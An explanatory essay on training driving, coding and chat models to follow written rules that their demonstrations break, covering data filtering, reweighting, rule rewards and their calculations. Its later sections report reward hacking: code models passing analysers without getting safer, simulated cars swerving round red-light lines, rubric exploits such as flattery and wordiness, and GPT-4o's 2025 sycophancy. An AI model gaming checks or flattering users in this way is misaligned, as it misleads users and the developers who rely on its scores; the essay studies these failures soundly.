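Tesla trained its driving network only on clips from customers' cars in which the driver "handled a situation well", according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk quoted by the blogger Philip Greenspun. Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The network worked poorly until it had trained on at least a million clips, and became very good after about one and a half million.

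Passengers rate Uber drivers, and they are more likely to notice a jerky stop than a rolling one at 2 mph, so a filter built on that standard could pass many rolling stops. When Musk demonstrated version 12 of Full Self-Driving in August 2023, he said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted, according to Kothari. Musk's general remedy for a bad decision was to supply more video of good drivers in that scenario, and Tesla Oracle (2023) reports that a mixture of ordinary code and AI selected the clips. Tesla probably taught full stops the same way, by finding the rare drivers who made them. During the demonstration, the car still slowed at one stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line, so the correction was incomplete.

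The 0.5% rate that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy quoted that day could be a share of approaches to stop signs or a share of drivers. If it is a share of approaches, someone would have to search about 200 of them to find each full stop, which is manageable with nearly two million cars on the road and very hard for a small company. But Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports it as the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. If each driver in Tesla's data passed ten signs and had an independent 59% chance of stopping fully at each, about 0.5% of them would stop at all ten. Tesla's drivers could then have behaved much like those in Colorado, and full stops would have been easy to find.

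Tesla seems to have used a different standard for other signs than for stop signs. Some of the 17 current and former Tesla labellers interviewed by Business Insider in 2024 said they had been told to ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*. One former worker thought the aim was for the software to drive like a human and not like a robot following rules. A Buffalo employee quoted by Futurism said the instruction made colleagues uncomfortable. These accounts are anonymous, but they illustrate a general weakness of filtering, which is that it enforces the standard the graders apply. An auditor who wants to know what a filtered dataset teaches should ask to see the graders' instructions.

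Adding clips to fix one behaviour can also disturb others, since every added clip lowers the share of the rest. Two of the former labellers Reuters (2026) interviewed said that each update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. Changing proportions in the data could be one cause, though their accounts don't establish this.

### Reweighting and effective sample size

An engineer who reweights the data keeps every clip but multiplies its term in the training sum by a weight. To move the share of full stops from r to a target t, each stop needs the weight

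$$w = \frac{t\,(1-r)}{(1-t)\,r},$$

with each roll keeping a weight of 1. If drivers stop at 10% of empty junctions and the target is 95%, then w = (0.95 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.1) = 171.

The dataset still has 80,000 empty-junction clips, but a few of them now dominate it. The effective sample size measures how much information is left. It is the number of equally weighted clips that would estimate an average, such as how hard drivers brake, with the same precision:

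$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 8,000 stops at weight 171 and 72,000 rolls at weight 1, this comes to 1,440,000² / 234,000,000, or about 8,860.

| Full stops in the data | Weight per stop | Clips | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 80,000 | 8,860 |
| 0.5% | 3,781 | 80,000 | 440 |

The 72,000 rolls therefore add the equivalent of about 860 clips to the 8,000 stops, and reweighting this heavily is hardly different from filtering. If only 0.5% of the clips show a full stop, the data contain 400 of them, and a large network shown each one thousands of times may memorise those junctions. Training also becomes erratic, because about 61% of random batches of 100 clips contain no full stop, and in the others a single clip outweighs everything else.

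A less demanding target reduces the effective sample size less. If the policy always takes its most probable action, stops only need to be a majority of the weighted data. A weight of 10 raises their share to 53% and leaves an effective sample size of about 26,500. Because that majority is so small, a slight modelling error at some junctions would make the policy roll through them again.

Collecting new demonstrations may be cheaper than either. One paid driver making a full stop every minute would record 440 in a little over seven hours, which matches the effective sample from 80,000 clips at the 0.5% rate. The engineer would also know why the driver stopped. But those stops would come from one person on a few streets, so a useful collection needs more drivers and places. People who know they are demonstrating may also drive stiffly.

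### Learning from a few marked failures

Sometimes there is no checker, but people have marked some bad examples, often crash recordings or chatbot answers that users reported. Offline safe imitation starts from a small set of marked failures and a large unmarked set that mixes good and bad behaviour. "Offline" means that the system learns only from recordings, without trying actions itself.

Training the policy to be as different as possible from the marked failures doesn't work well, because the usual measure of difference has no upper limit and training can run off towards infinity. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), subtract the failures from the mixture instead. If a share α of the unmarked data is bad, the good behaviour is

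$$d_{\text{good}} = \frac{d_{\text{all}} - \alpha\, d_{\text{bad}}}{1-\alpha},$$

where each d gives how often every combination of situation and action occurs. Nobody knows α, so SafeDICE uses the largest value that leaves no frequency negative. It then clones the unmarked data, with weights that make it resemble the good part.

At the invented junctions, this works if the marked clips are a fair sample of all the rolls. The largest possible α is then 0.77, the true share of departures, and subtracting removes every roll. Because of the marks, the lawful minority becomes all of the good data, whereas ILEED, the method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise, would have treated it as random noise.

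But crash recordings aren't a fair sample. Suppose half of the marked clips come from junctions with cross traffic, where only 5,000 of the 77,000 rolls happened. The largest possible α is then 0.1, because a larger one would make the frequency of rolling in traffic negative. Subtracting removes all the rolls in traffic but few of the others, so the policy would make a full stop at about 11% of empty junctions instead of 10%.

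Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or press buttons without breaking safety limits. They generated the data with two programs, one trained to respect the limits and one trained to ignore them. SafeDICE was safer than the alternatives on almost every measure. In one walking task, its advantage grew as the number of marked failures fell from 50 to 5.

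*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran) learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each action in each situation. It draws a "bag" of K marked failures and a bag of K unmarked recordings, and trains the cost so that the marked bag has the higher average total. This relies on a large enough unmarked bag almost certainly containing a good recording. If a share g of the unmarked recordings is good, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − g)^K. If 10% of them show full stops, that chance is 57% for a bag of 8 and 99.9% for a bag of 64. If only 0.5% do, it takes a bag of about 600 to reach 95%.

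One good recording in a large bag lowers the average only slightly. The proof that the marked bag will score higher assumes that all failures are similarly severe, which is doubtful when rolls range from 1 to 15 mph.

SafeMIL then clones the unmarked recordings with the weight

$$w(\tau) = e^{-C(\tau)/\beta},$$

where C(τ) is the estimated total cost of recording τ and β sets how sharply the weight falls as the cost rises. To give a stop 171 times the weight of a roll, its estimated cost would have to be lower by 5.14β. The loss of effective sample size is then the same as before, because the weights are the same however the engineer arrived at them.

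Burnwal and colleagues used 50 marked failures and 200 unmarked recordings in six simulated tasks. In three of them a robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three it had to navigate around hazards. By their safety measure, SafeMIL's median result was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. SafeMIL was the safest method in all three speed tasks, but in one navigation task a version of T-REX, the ranking method, was safer.

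*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, drops the weights. It clones all the unmarked data and adds a penalty for actions that the learned cost predicts will lead to trouble later. The penalty becomes stronger when the policy chooses actions with a higher learned cost than those the demonstrators chose. Unlike a weight, which can only change how much a recorded action counts, the penalty can push the policy away from what most of the recordings show.

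OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better than its best competitor on average over the six tasks, and SafeDICE did little better than plain cloning in most of them. Burnwal and colleagues attribute SafeDICE's result to its assumption that each recording is either good or bad, when the data contained every degree of violation. Recordings of drivers at stop signs resemble the data in this newer test, since drivers cross the line at every speed from zero upwards.

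OSIL still beat the other methods when a fifth of the marked failures were mislabelled, though its results worsened as the errors increased. It may not learn to avoid a kind of failure that nobody marked. This limitation matters more in practice than in the tests, where Burnwal and colleagues drew the marked failures at random from the 30% of recordings with the worst true safety scores, which the learning program never saw. Outside a simulator, the marks cover only the failures that people happened to notice and report.

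### Replacing the action

Relabelling keeps the recorded situation but replaces the driver's action with the correct one. All 72,000 rolls become examples of where to stop, so the engineer keeps every junction and the full effective sample size. However, the new action may no longer have been possible, given what the driver had already done.

If a car slows steadily from 30 mph to 5 mph over the last 50 metres before the line, it brakes at about 1.7 metres per second squared.

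| Distance to the line | Recorded speed | Braking needed to stop at the line (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 19 mph | 1.9 |
| 5 m | 11 mph | 2.2 |
| 2 m | 8 mph | 3.0 |
| 0.5 m | 6 mph | 6.7 |

Twenty metres before the line, the driver who will roll and the driver who will stop are doing almost the same thing, so a small correction is enough to turn the roll into a stop. At half a metre, only an emergency stop would work, so an engineer who relabels just the moment of crossing would teach the car to slam on the brakes at the line. The correction has to begin early, and the last metre is better left out. Based on the table, a milder filter is also possible, which would keep the first 30 metres of every approach and delete only the end of the rolls.

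Relabelling can change the action in a clip, but it can't show what would have happened next. None of the 72,000 clips shows a car standing still at an empty junction, so none shows how to pull away again. A model trained only on relabelled clips might stop and stay there. The other road users in a clip are also reacting to the roll, and the driver behind might have braked if the car in front had stopped. The problem is worse in surgery, where a reviewer can mark the moment of cutting as "don't cut yet", but the video contains none of the careful dissection that should have come first.

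DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell introduced in 2011, also fills this gap. An expert supplies the right action for situations the policy itself reached. For example, once the policy has stopped at an empty junction, the expert can show it when to go. In plain cloning, small errors can compound until the total error grows with the square of the task's length. Under favourable conditions, DAgger's total error grows only in proportion to the length.

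To teach the written standard with DAgger, the expert must label each situation with what the rule requires, not what they would do themselves. The old rolls must also be removed, because DAgger normally keeps all earlier data. With 72,000 rolls still in the dataset, an engineer would need 1.36 million corrective stops to raise the share of stops at empty junctions to 95%. A program can calculate the corrections for something as simple as braking to a line. DAgger also requires an unfinished policy to act, which is acceptable in a simulator or with a safety driver, but not on a patient.

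Judgements are easier to relabel than actions. If raters broke their instructions by preferring the longer of two chatbot answers, a reviewer can simply reverse the verdict. But if a developer replaces an answer in the middle of a conversation, the user's next message still responds to the old one, so the developer has to end the conversation at the new answer or rewrite the rest.

### Rewriting the whole example

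Code is well suited to complete rewriting because one program can produce new examples and others can test them. For their method, Secure-Instruct, Li and colleagues started with a public catalogue of software weaknesses and had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write short programs that each contained a given weakness. They kept the 475 of 1,560 programs that two security scanners both flagged as vulnerable. The language models then wrote five repairs for each program, and the scanners checked the repairs. After Li and colleagues removed near-copies of the test questions, 856 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code remained.

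Li and colleagues also tried asking for secure code directly. This produced 15,600 examples covering 44 weaknesses, whereas the pairs covered 25. The larger set gave better results on the main benchmark, but the two performed about equally when the larger one was cut to the same size. Starting from a mistake added little, at least when a model had written the mistake on request.

The researchers trained four small models from 2023 on the examples and tested them in two ways. On one benchmark, the scanner CodeQL decided whether code was secure. On the other, called CWEval, researchers had written security tests that ran the code. These are the results for the 15,600 direct examples:

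| Model | Secure according to CodeQL, before → after | Secure according to tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% → 69.8% | 17.8% → 33.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% → 66.4% | 20.4% → 27.9% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% → 67.5% | 16.2% → 15.5% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% → 57.0% | 17.9% → 16.4% |

All four models improved according to CodeQL, but only two improved on the second benchmark, which tests code by running it. CodeQL was also one of the scanners used to select the training examples, so the other two models may have learned to pass its checks without writing safer code. Li and colleagues have some evidence against this, since they read 291 programs that CodeQL had marked as secure and found that all of them were. The second benchmark's tasks may instead be too hard for the two weaker models. Either way, a scanner used to select the training data shouldn't be the only test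 of the result.

Rewriting can also damage the skill the demonstrations were meant to teach. After training on the pairs, CodeGen2-7B solved 8.1% of the problems in a standard programming test, down from 15.3%, even though Li and colleagues had mixed in ordinary code to prevent this. CodeLlama-7B improved from 25.5% to 34.7%. The new examples average about 50 lines and illustrate one weakness each, so a model learns little from them about keeping a large program secure. A repair that is correct on its own may also break other parts of a real program that relied on the old version.

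Developers of chat models can have a model rewrite its own answers. Anthropic introduced this in 2022 as the first stage of Constitutional AI. A model trained to be helpful answered requests meant to draw out harmful answers. It then criticised each answer against a written principle, picked at random from a list of 16, and rewrote the answer to remove the fault. The model repeated this several times, and Anthropic then trained a model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without a critique.

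The method depends on a capable model to do the rewriting. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's. Attempts to draw out harmful answers succeeded about 41% less often, but helpfulness scores fell by about 10%, and the final model showed signs of collapse, which is degradation caused by training on a model's own output. A model also can't fix faults it doesn't recognise. If it favours long answers, as the raters do, its revisions will probably be long too.

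Anthropic has since relied more on written principles to produce the data. When it published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to create training material, including conversations, answers that fit the principles, and rankings of possible answers. This avoids copying people's shortcuts, but it also removes the human behaviour that might have exposed a badly written principle. Human reviewers then have to look for such faults, because a model that misreads a principle when writing an answer is likely to misread it again when checking one.

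## Adding written rules to the training objective

Changing the data works only if someone can find, correct or write enough good examples. An engineer can instead keep the recordings unchanged and add a term for the written rules to the training objective, since standard behaviour cloning has none. A checker scores the actions that the policy proposes, and training raises that score, called a rule reward, while keeping the policy close to the demonstrations. The policy can then learn an action that hardly anyone in the recordings took, but it can also learn any other action that happens to score well.

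### Penalties, multipliers and priority orders

The simplest version charges a fixed penalty w for each violation. Let C(s, a) be 1 if action a breaks the rule in situation s and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log \pi(a \mid s)] \;-\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(s,a)].$$

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning, averaged over the recordings. At the invented fleet's empty junctions, where drivers stop fully 10% of the time, a policy that stops with probability p scores 0.1 log p + 0.9 log(1 − p) − w(1 − p). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives w = 0.9/(1 − p) − 0.1/p. The same calculation works for junctions with cross traffic.

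| Penalty w | Full stops, empty junction | Full stops, cross traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 75% |
| 1.6 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 82% | 96% |
| 17.9 | 95% | 99% |
| 89.9 | 99% | 99.7% |

A small penalty removes most rolls, but removing the last few takes a much larger one. Once rolls are rare, their share is roughly 0.9/w, so halving it requires doubling the penalty w. No finite penalty produces a policy that always stops, because the cloning loss for such a policy is infinite.

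Leaving the stop-sign rule out of the reward can produce rolling stops even without human examples. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars without demonstrations by having them drive among copies of themselves. The reward penalized crossing a red light but not crossing a stop line, because the map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, the cars generally stopped at stop signs only if another vehicle was approaching.

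A second approach asks the engineer for a tolerable violation rate, κ, instead of a price:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le \kappa.$$

J is everything else that training pursues, which here means resemblance to the drivers. Training replaces the fixed w with a multiplier λ and adjusts it after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \nu(\hat{C} - \kappa)\},$$

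where Ĉ is the violation rate the checker has just measured and ν is the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the rule too often and falls once the rate is below the limit. With separate limits of 5% for each kind of junction, it would settle at 17.9 for empty junctions and 4.2 for busy ones, and the engineer wouldn't need to know either number beforehand.

The multiplier works properly only if the checker is nearly always right. The hypothetical surgical checker with 80% sensitivity would fail 20% of operations even if they all met the standard. The model could then meet a 5% limit on failures only by exploiting the checker's errors, and λ would keep rising until training optimized only for the checker's verdict. The engineer has to correct the measured failure rate for the checker's errors before comparing it with the limit.

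These limits also apply to averages, so a 5% limit across all junctions would permit a policy that rolls through a quarter of the busy ones, as long as it always stops at empty ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn a separate multiplier for every situation. A neural network has to estimate that many multipliers, and an overshoot in one situation spreads to similar ones, which makes training oscillate. The paper proposes training the network towards a calculated target for each multiplier instead of raising the multiplier after every violation.

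*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on chat models, argues for going back to a fixed penalty but applying it only to the excess over the limit, w × max(0, E[C] − κ). In the stop-sign example, any w above 17.9 would then give exactly 95% full stops, so the engineer only has to make w large enough. This limit is also an average, so if a violation must never happen, something outside the policy has to block the action.

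The third approach is a strict priority order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, set it out in two stages for systems that learn only from recordings. The first stage finds how low the violations can go, and the second maximises the reward R among policies that stay within the limit:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}} \in \arg\min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C], \qquad \pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le \kappa} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R].$$

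When there are several rules, training addresses them in order of priority. For cars at junctions without signals, for example, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The order would come from a rulebook like the one Censi and colleagues describe.

Very large penalties are an unreliable substitute. *LPPG-RL* (2025) argues that extreme hand-picked weights don't guarantee that the higher-priority goals hold. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points, an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one loses only 0.1 points on average, and the reward for saving a little time can outweigh that.

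A literal priority order has a different defect, which is that tiny differences in estimated violations can decide the action. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) has the system choose the action with the fewest expected violations and consider the reward last. But a network's estimates are almost never exactly equal. If one action has an estimated 0.0100 violations and another 0.0101, the system chooses the first, however slow or uncomfortable it is. Practical versions therefore allow some slack. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reviews earlier work that used thresholds or let the system accept a specified loss in a higher-priority goal.

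Yang and colleagues also require both stages to stay close to the recorded behaviour, since a system that can't experiment has no evidence about actions nobody took. They cap the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the demonstrators at a tolerance ε. When the demonstrators usually break a rule, this tolerance can affect compliance more than the rule's priority does. For a policy that always stops at junctions where drivers stop 10% of the time, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3. If the engineer set ε to 0.5 for those junctions, the policy could stop no more than about half the time, even if the rule had top priority.

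### The Surrey study

The clearest test of combining rule rewards with demonstrations comes from the University of Surrey paper *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026). A small driving model first imitated about 20,000 frames of simulated driving, learning to predict the throttle and steering from a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation instruction. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model using three checks based on the UK Highway Code: speed suited to the conditions (Rule 125), a safe following distance (Rule 126), and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists (Rule H).

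The checker uses a separate vision model to identify facts in the image, such as "wet road" or "pedestrian waiting to cross". A logic program uses those facts to determine which rules apply and how strict they should be. The desired speed, for example, is the lowest of the limits set by the road layout, other road users, weather and visibility. The checker then projects the car's motion a short way ahead under the proposed action and scores each rule +1 if the car would satisfy it, −1 if it would break it, and 0 if the rule doesn't apply.

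With n rules active, the reward for a proposed action a is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r(a) \;+\; 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} \;-\; \lVert a - a^{*} \rVert^2,$$

where s_r is the score on rule r, n_pass is the number of rules satisfied, and a* is the demonstrated action. The last term is the squared distance from the demonstration.

Training compares four proposed actions in each scene. In a scene where all three rules apply, three proposals might match the demonstrated throttle but fail to slow for a pedestrian, while the fourth slows by moving the throttle 0.3 away from the demonstration. The first three would each score 1/3 + 0.033 = 0.37, and the fourth would score 1 + 0.05 − 0.09 = 0.96. The average is 0.515, so the best of the three methods that Dagda and colleagues tested would make the fourth action more likely, in proportion to its 0.445 lead over the average, and the others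 less likely. If all four proposals had failed to slow, the policy would have learned nothing from the pedestrian rule.

Dagda and colleagues tested the result on about 3,600 new frames:

| Check | Imitation only | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Priority for pedestrians and cyclists | 0% | 100% |
| Speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |

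The following-distance row converts the study's average scores of 0.75 and 0.80, on a scale from −1 to +1, into pass rates. The pass rate improved only slightly, perhaps because a safe gap depends on what the car ahead does next, and a single short projection contains little information about that.

The imitation-only policy's most serious failure was that it never gave way when Rule H required it. It still passed 92.9% of the time overall, so Rule H can account for at most about 7% of what the overall rate counts. Someone who saw only that rate could have mistaken the policy for a fairly lawful driver.

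A scripted program, not a person, gave the demonstrations. It drove the simulated car along a route, controlled its speed, and reacted to red lights and to obstacles ahead. Dagda and colleagues attribute the imitation policy's failures on icy roads partly to rule-breaking in the demonstrations. The study is therefore a fair test of whether a rule reward can correct a demonstrator's omissions. But gaps in a script may be easier to correct than a human habit that varies with traffic, haste and mood.

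The icy-road figure is less reliable than it looks. The study lists only clear and rainy weather for its recordings, and the label "icy" came from the vision model. Some of those frames may show roads that were only wet. If so, the policy would have learned to comply with a mistaken label, and the test would have counted this as perfect compliance.

The same checker was used to train the policy and to grade it. An error in the vision model or the thresholds would affect both, so the 97.6% measures how well the policy satisfies this checker. Testing was also offline. The model predicted actions for recorded frames and never had to respond to the consequences, such as another car closing in behind after it braked.

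It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the rules. Reinforcement learning ran for 15 passes through the data, after four of imitation, and its reward included resemblance to the demonstrations. The average throttle error fell from 47% to 19%, so the model also imitated the demonstrations much better after the second stage. The study didn't test continued training with the imitation term alone. Dagda and colleagues did test leaving out one rule at a time. Removing Rule H from the reward raised violations of Rule H from 0% to 6.1%, but removing the speed rule instead raised them to 5.4%. These rates may be shares of all frames, rather than of the frames where each rule applied. The same table puts following-distance violations at 5.9%, although about 10% of the frames where that rule applied were violations. The 6.1% therefore can't safely be compared with the imitation policy's 100%.

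### How far a rule can move the policy

The reward formula determines how large a departure from the demonstration a rule can justify. Correcting one broken rule changes its score from −1 to +1 and earns its share of the bonus, for a gain of 2.05/n. Moving the throttle a distance d from the demonstrated value costs d², if the rest of the action stays the same. The correction pays only if

$$\lambda d^2 < \frac{2.05}{n},$$

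where λ is now the weight on imitation, which Dagda and colleagues set to 1. The throttle runs from 0 to 1.

| Active rules | Gain from correcting one | Largest worthwhile throttle change, λ = 1 | Largest worthwhile throttle change, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | Any | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.03 | Any | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

At the study's setting, the demonstration could outweigh a rule only when all three rules applied and the correction needed a throttle change of more than 0.83. So the rules had nearly strict priority, although the formula looks like a compromise. With an imitation weight of 4, the threshold falls to 0.41, and a policy might ease off for a pedestrian but not brake hard.

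Averaging also weakens each rule as the list grows. If all 19 rules in the benchmark by Chang and colleagues applied at once, correcting one would justify a throttle change of only 0.33, even at the weight the study used. An engineer who added a rule about signalling would therefore weaken the rule about pedestrians. Summing the scores would avoid this, but busy scenes would then dominate training.

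The average also doesn't rank the rules by importance. Failing to yield to a pedestrian while obeying the other two rules scores 0.37, and so does slightly exceeding the desired speed while yielding. If one of the two rules must be broken, the imitation term determines which, based on the behaviour of the demonstrator the rules were meant to correct. A rulebook would give priority to yielding to the pedestrian.

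### Security rewards for code

In coding, the written standard is usually a catalogue of known weaknesses, and running a program's tests can measure whether the program works. The natural reward adds a score for meeting the standard to a score for working code. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gave 60% of the weight to working code and 40% to a clean report from Bandit, a static analyser that searches code for risky patterns without running it. The experiment tested only 20 prompts per model and every output was clean, so it cannot show whether the security term helped. Their earlier comparison of models without this training is more informative. The model that wrote valid Python only 20% of the time had clean reports for 99.7% of its outputs, compared with 96.3% for the model that wrote valid Python 83% of the time. Broken code contains fewer flaws for an analyser to find, so a reward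 for clean reports alone would favour it.

Static analysers have other drawbacks for training. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that they cover a limited set of weaknesses, that they are slow when training needs thousands of verdicts per step, and that many can't check a fragment that doesn't compile. Its method, SecCoderX, uses a language model as the checker instead. Wu and colleagues generated 24,000 programming tasks, each designed to elicit one particular weakness, and told the checker which weakness to look for. Narrowing the check in this way raised the checker's F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, from 64.0 to 67.9. The checker was still fairly poor, since on average about 41% of the code it flagged in the tests was fine.

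The rest of the reward is there to stop the model from deleting the feature along with the flaw. Wu and colleagues compare each answer with the one the model gave before training:

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{sec}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{sec}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{sim}}).$$

The security term is 2 if the checker finds no weakness and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 for code of similar length and −2 for code less than half as long, and r_sim measures structural similarity from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted, secure program with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6, while the insecure original scores 2. An answer that passes the checker by deleting most of the program, with a similarity of 0.2, scores −3.8, which is worse than leaving the flaw in place. None of these terms checks whether the program works, so broken code with the right structure can still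 earn full marks.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* that many weaknesses are confined to a line or two of code. A model can't tell from one score for a long program which part was bad. They therefore use a stronger model to mark the tokens (the word-sized pieces in which a language model writes) that make the program safe, such as a check on the size of an input. Each marked token earns a fixed bonus. If the program has a weakness, a penalty is spread over all its tokens. As written, the formula doesn't cap the total bonus, so a model could in principle earn more by adding redundant checks.

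Both methods improved the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Method | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Secure code | 47.6% | 54.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Functionality on the same tasks | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Secure code, discounted for faults | 32.5% | 35.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | General programming (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Quan and colleagues | Secure and correct, C and C++ | 28.9% | 38.5% |
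| Quan and colleagues | Secure and correct, Python | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| Quan and colleagues | General programming (HumanEval Pro) | 65.9% | 69.5% |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show which method is better. SecCoderX's main achievement was to avoid a large loss of working code. When Wu and colleagues ran two earlier methods on the same model, the discounted score fell to about 20% with each, because the models wrote much less working code. The improvement they describe as roughly 10% is relative and amounts to 3.4 percentage points.

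In Quan and colleagues' results, the gain from reinforcement learning seems to have come from the token-level rewards. Supervised training on repaired code raised the C and C++ score from 28.9% to 32.7%, adding ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 30.8%, and adding the token-level rewards raised it to 38.5%. The scores differ by multiples of about 1.9 points, which suggests a test of about 52 tasks. The final increase would then represent only four tasks.

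### Gaming the checker

A policy that trains against a checker for long enough tends to find its mistakes. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, trained two sizes of the same model with several security rewards, giving half the weight to security and half to ordinary tests. One reward came from a static analyser and another from a model trained to judge code. A third, their own FALCON, attacks the program and looks at what happens. They then measured how often each trained model wrote code that was both secure and working, using tests that played no part in training:

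| Security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and trained judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON (running attacks) | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every reward rose steadily during training, but with the static analyser or the trained judge, the smaller model's results on the independent tests eventually fell. Averaging those two checkers didn't help, presumably because both read the code without running it and can miss the same things. Adding FALCON to either one did help, and the combinations reached 52–57% on the smaller model and 71–77% on the larger. A second checker is therefore more likely to help if it gets its evidence in a different way.

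Driving policies exploit gaps in definitions too. The simulator that Sisask and colleagues used represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. The policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others occurred because training and testing defined a violation differently. The cars had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which training allowed but the test didn't. The raw count of 110 would suggest that the policy ignores red lights, but the mismatch in definitions was the larger problem.

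### Rules for chat answers

Rules for chat answers are harder to check because many of them concern tone and judgement. In 2024 OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards, which break a guideline into small statements that a language model can judge true or false. For a request the model should decline, these might be that the answer declines, that it includes a brief apology, and that it doesn't lecture the user. The training reward becomes

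$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{pref}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where x is the request, y is the answer, R_pref is a reward model trained on people's preferences, and φ_i is the judge's score for statement i. The weights w_i are fixed penalties and bonuses like those at the stop sign. If developers change a guideline, they can rewrite the statements without paying people to rate thousands of answers again.

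More recent methods use rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often written for a particular question, that a language model marks one by one. Rubrics extend the idea from refusals to almost any open-ended answer, but they also give the policy more ways to raise its score without improving its answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness as common exploits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how a policy might learn that opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. It proposes scoring each batch of answers to a question on a random selection of the criteria, so that a trick aimed at one criterion works less reliably.

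A better judge fixes only part of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models from different developers. Stronger training judges gave much less undeserved credit, though still some. But when the rubric left out an important kind of fault, even strong judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model had met the criteria but become worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes rubrics harder to exploit by checking whatever it can with ordinary programs, showing the judge only the material needed for each criterion, and handling critical violations separately so that good marks elsewhere don't cancel them out.

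A well-known conflict between written guidance and what people reward arose in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages this. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

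This can happen even though nobody removes a rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user approval scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and user approval 0.2, the candid answer's total is higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's total is higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The written guidance is the same in both cases, but a model trained with the second set of weights learns to flatter.

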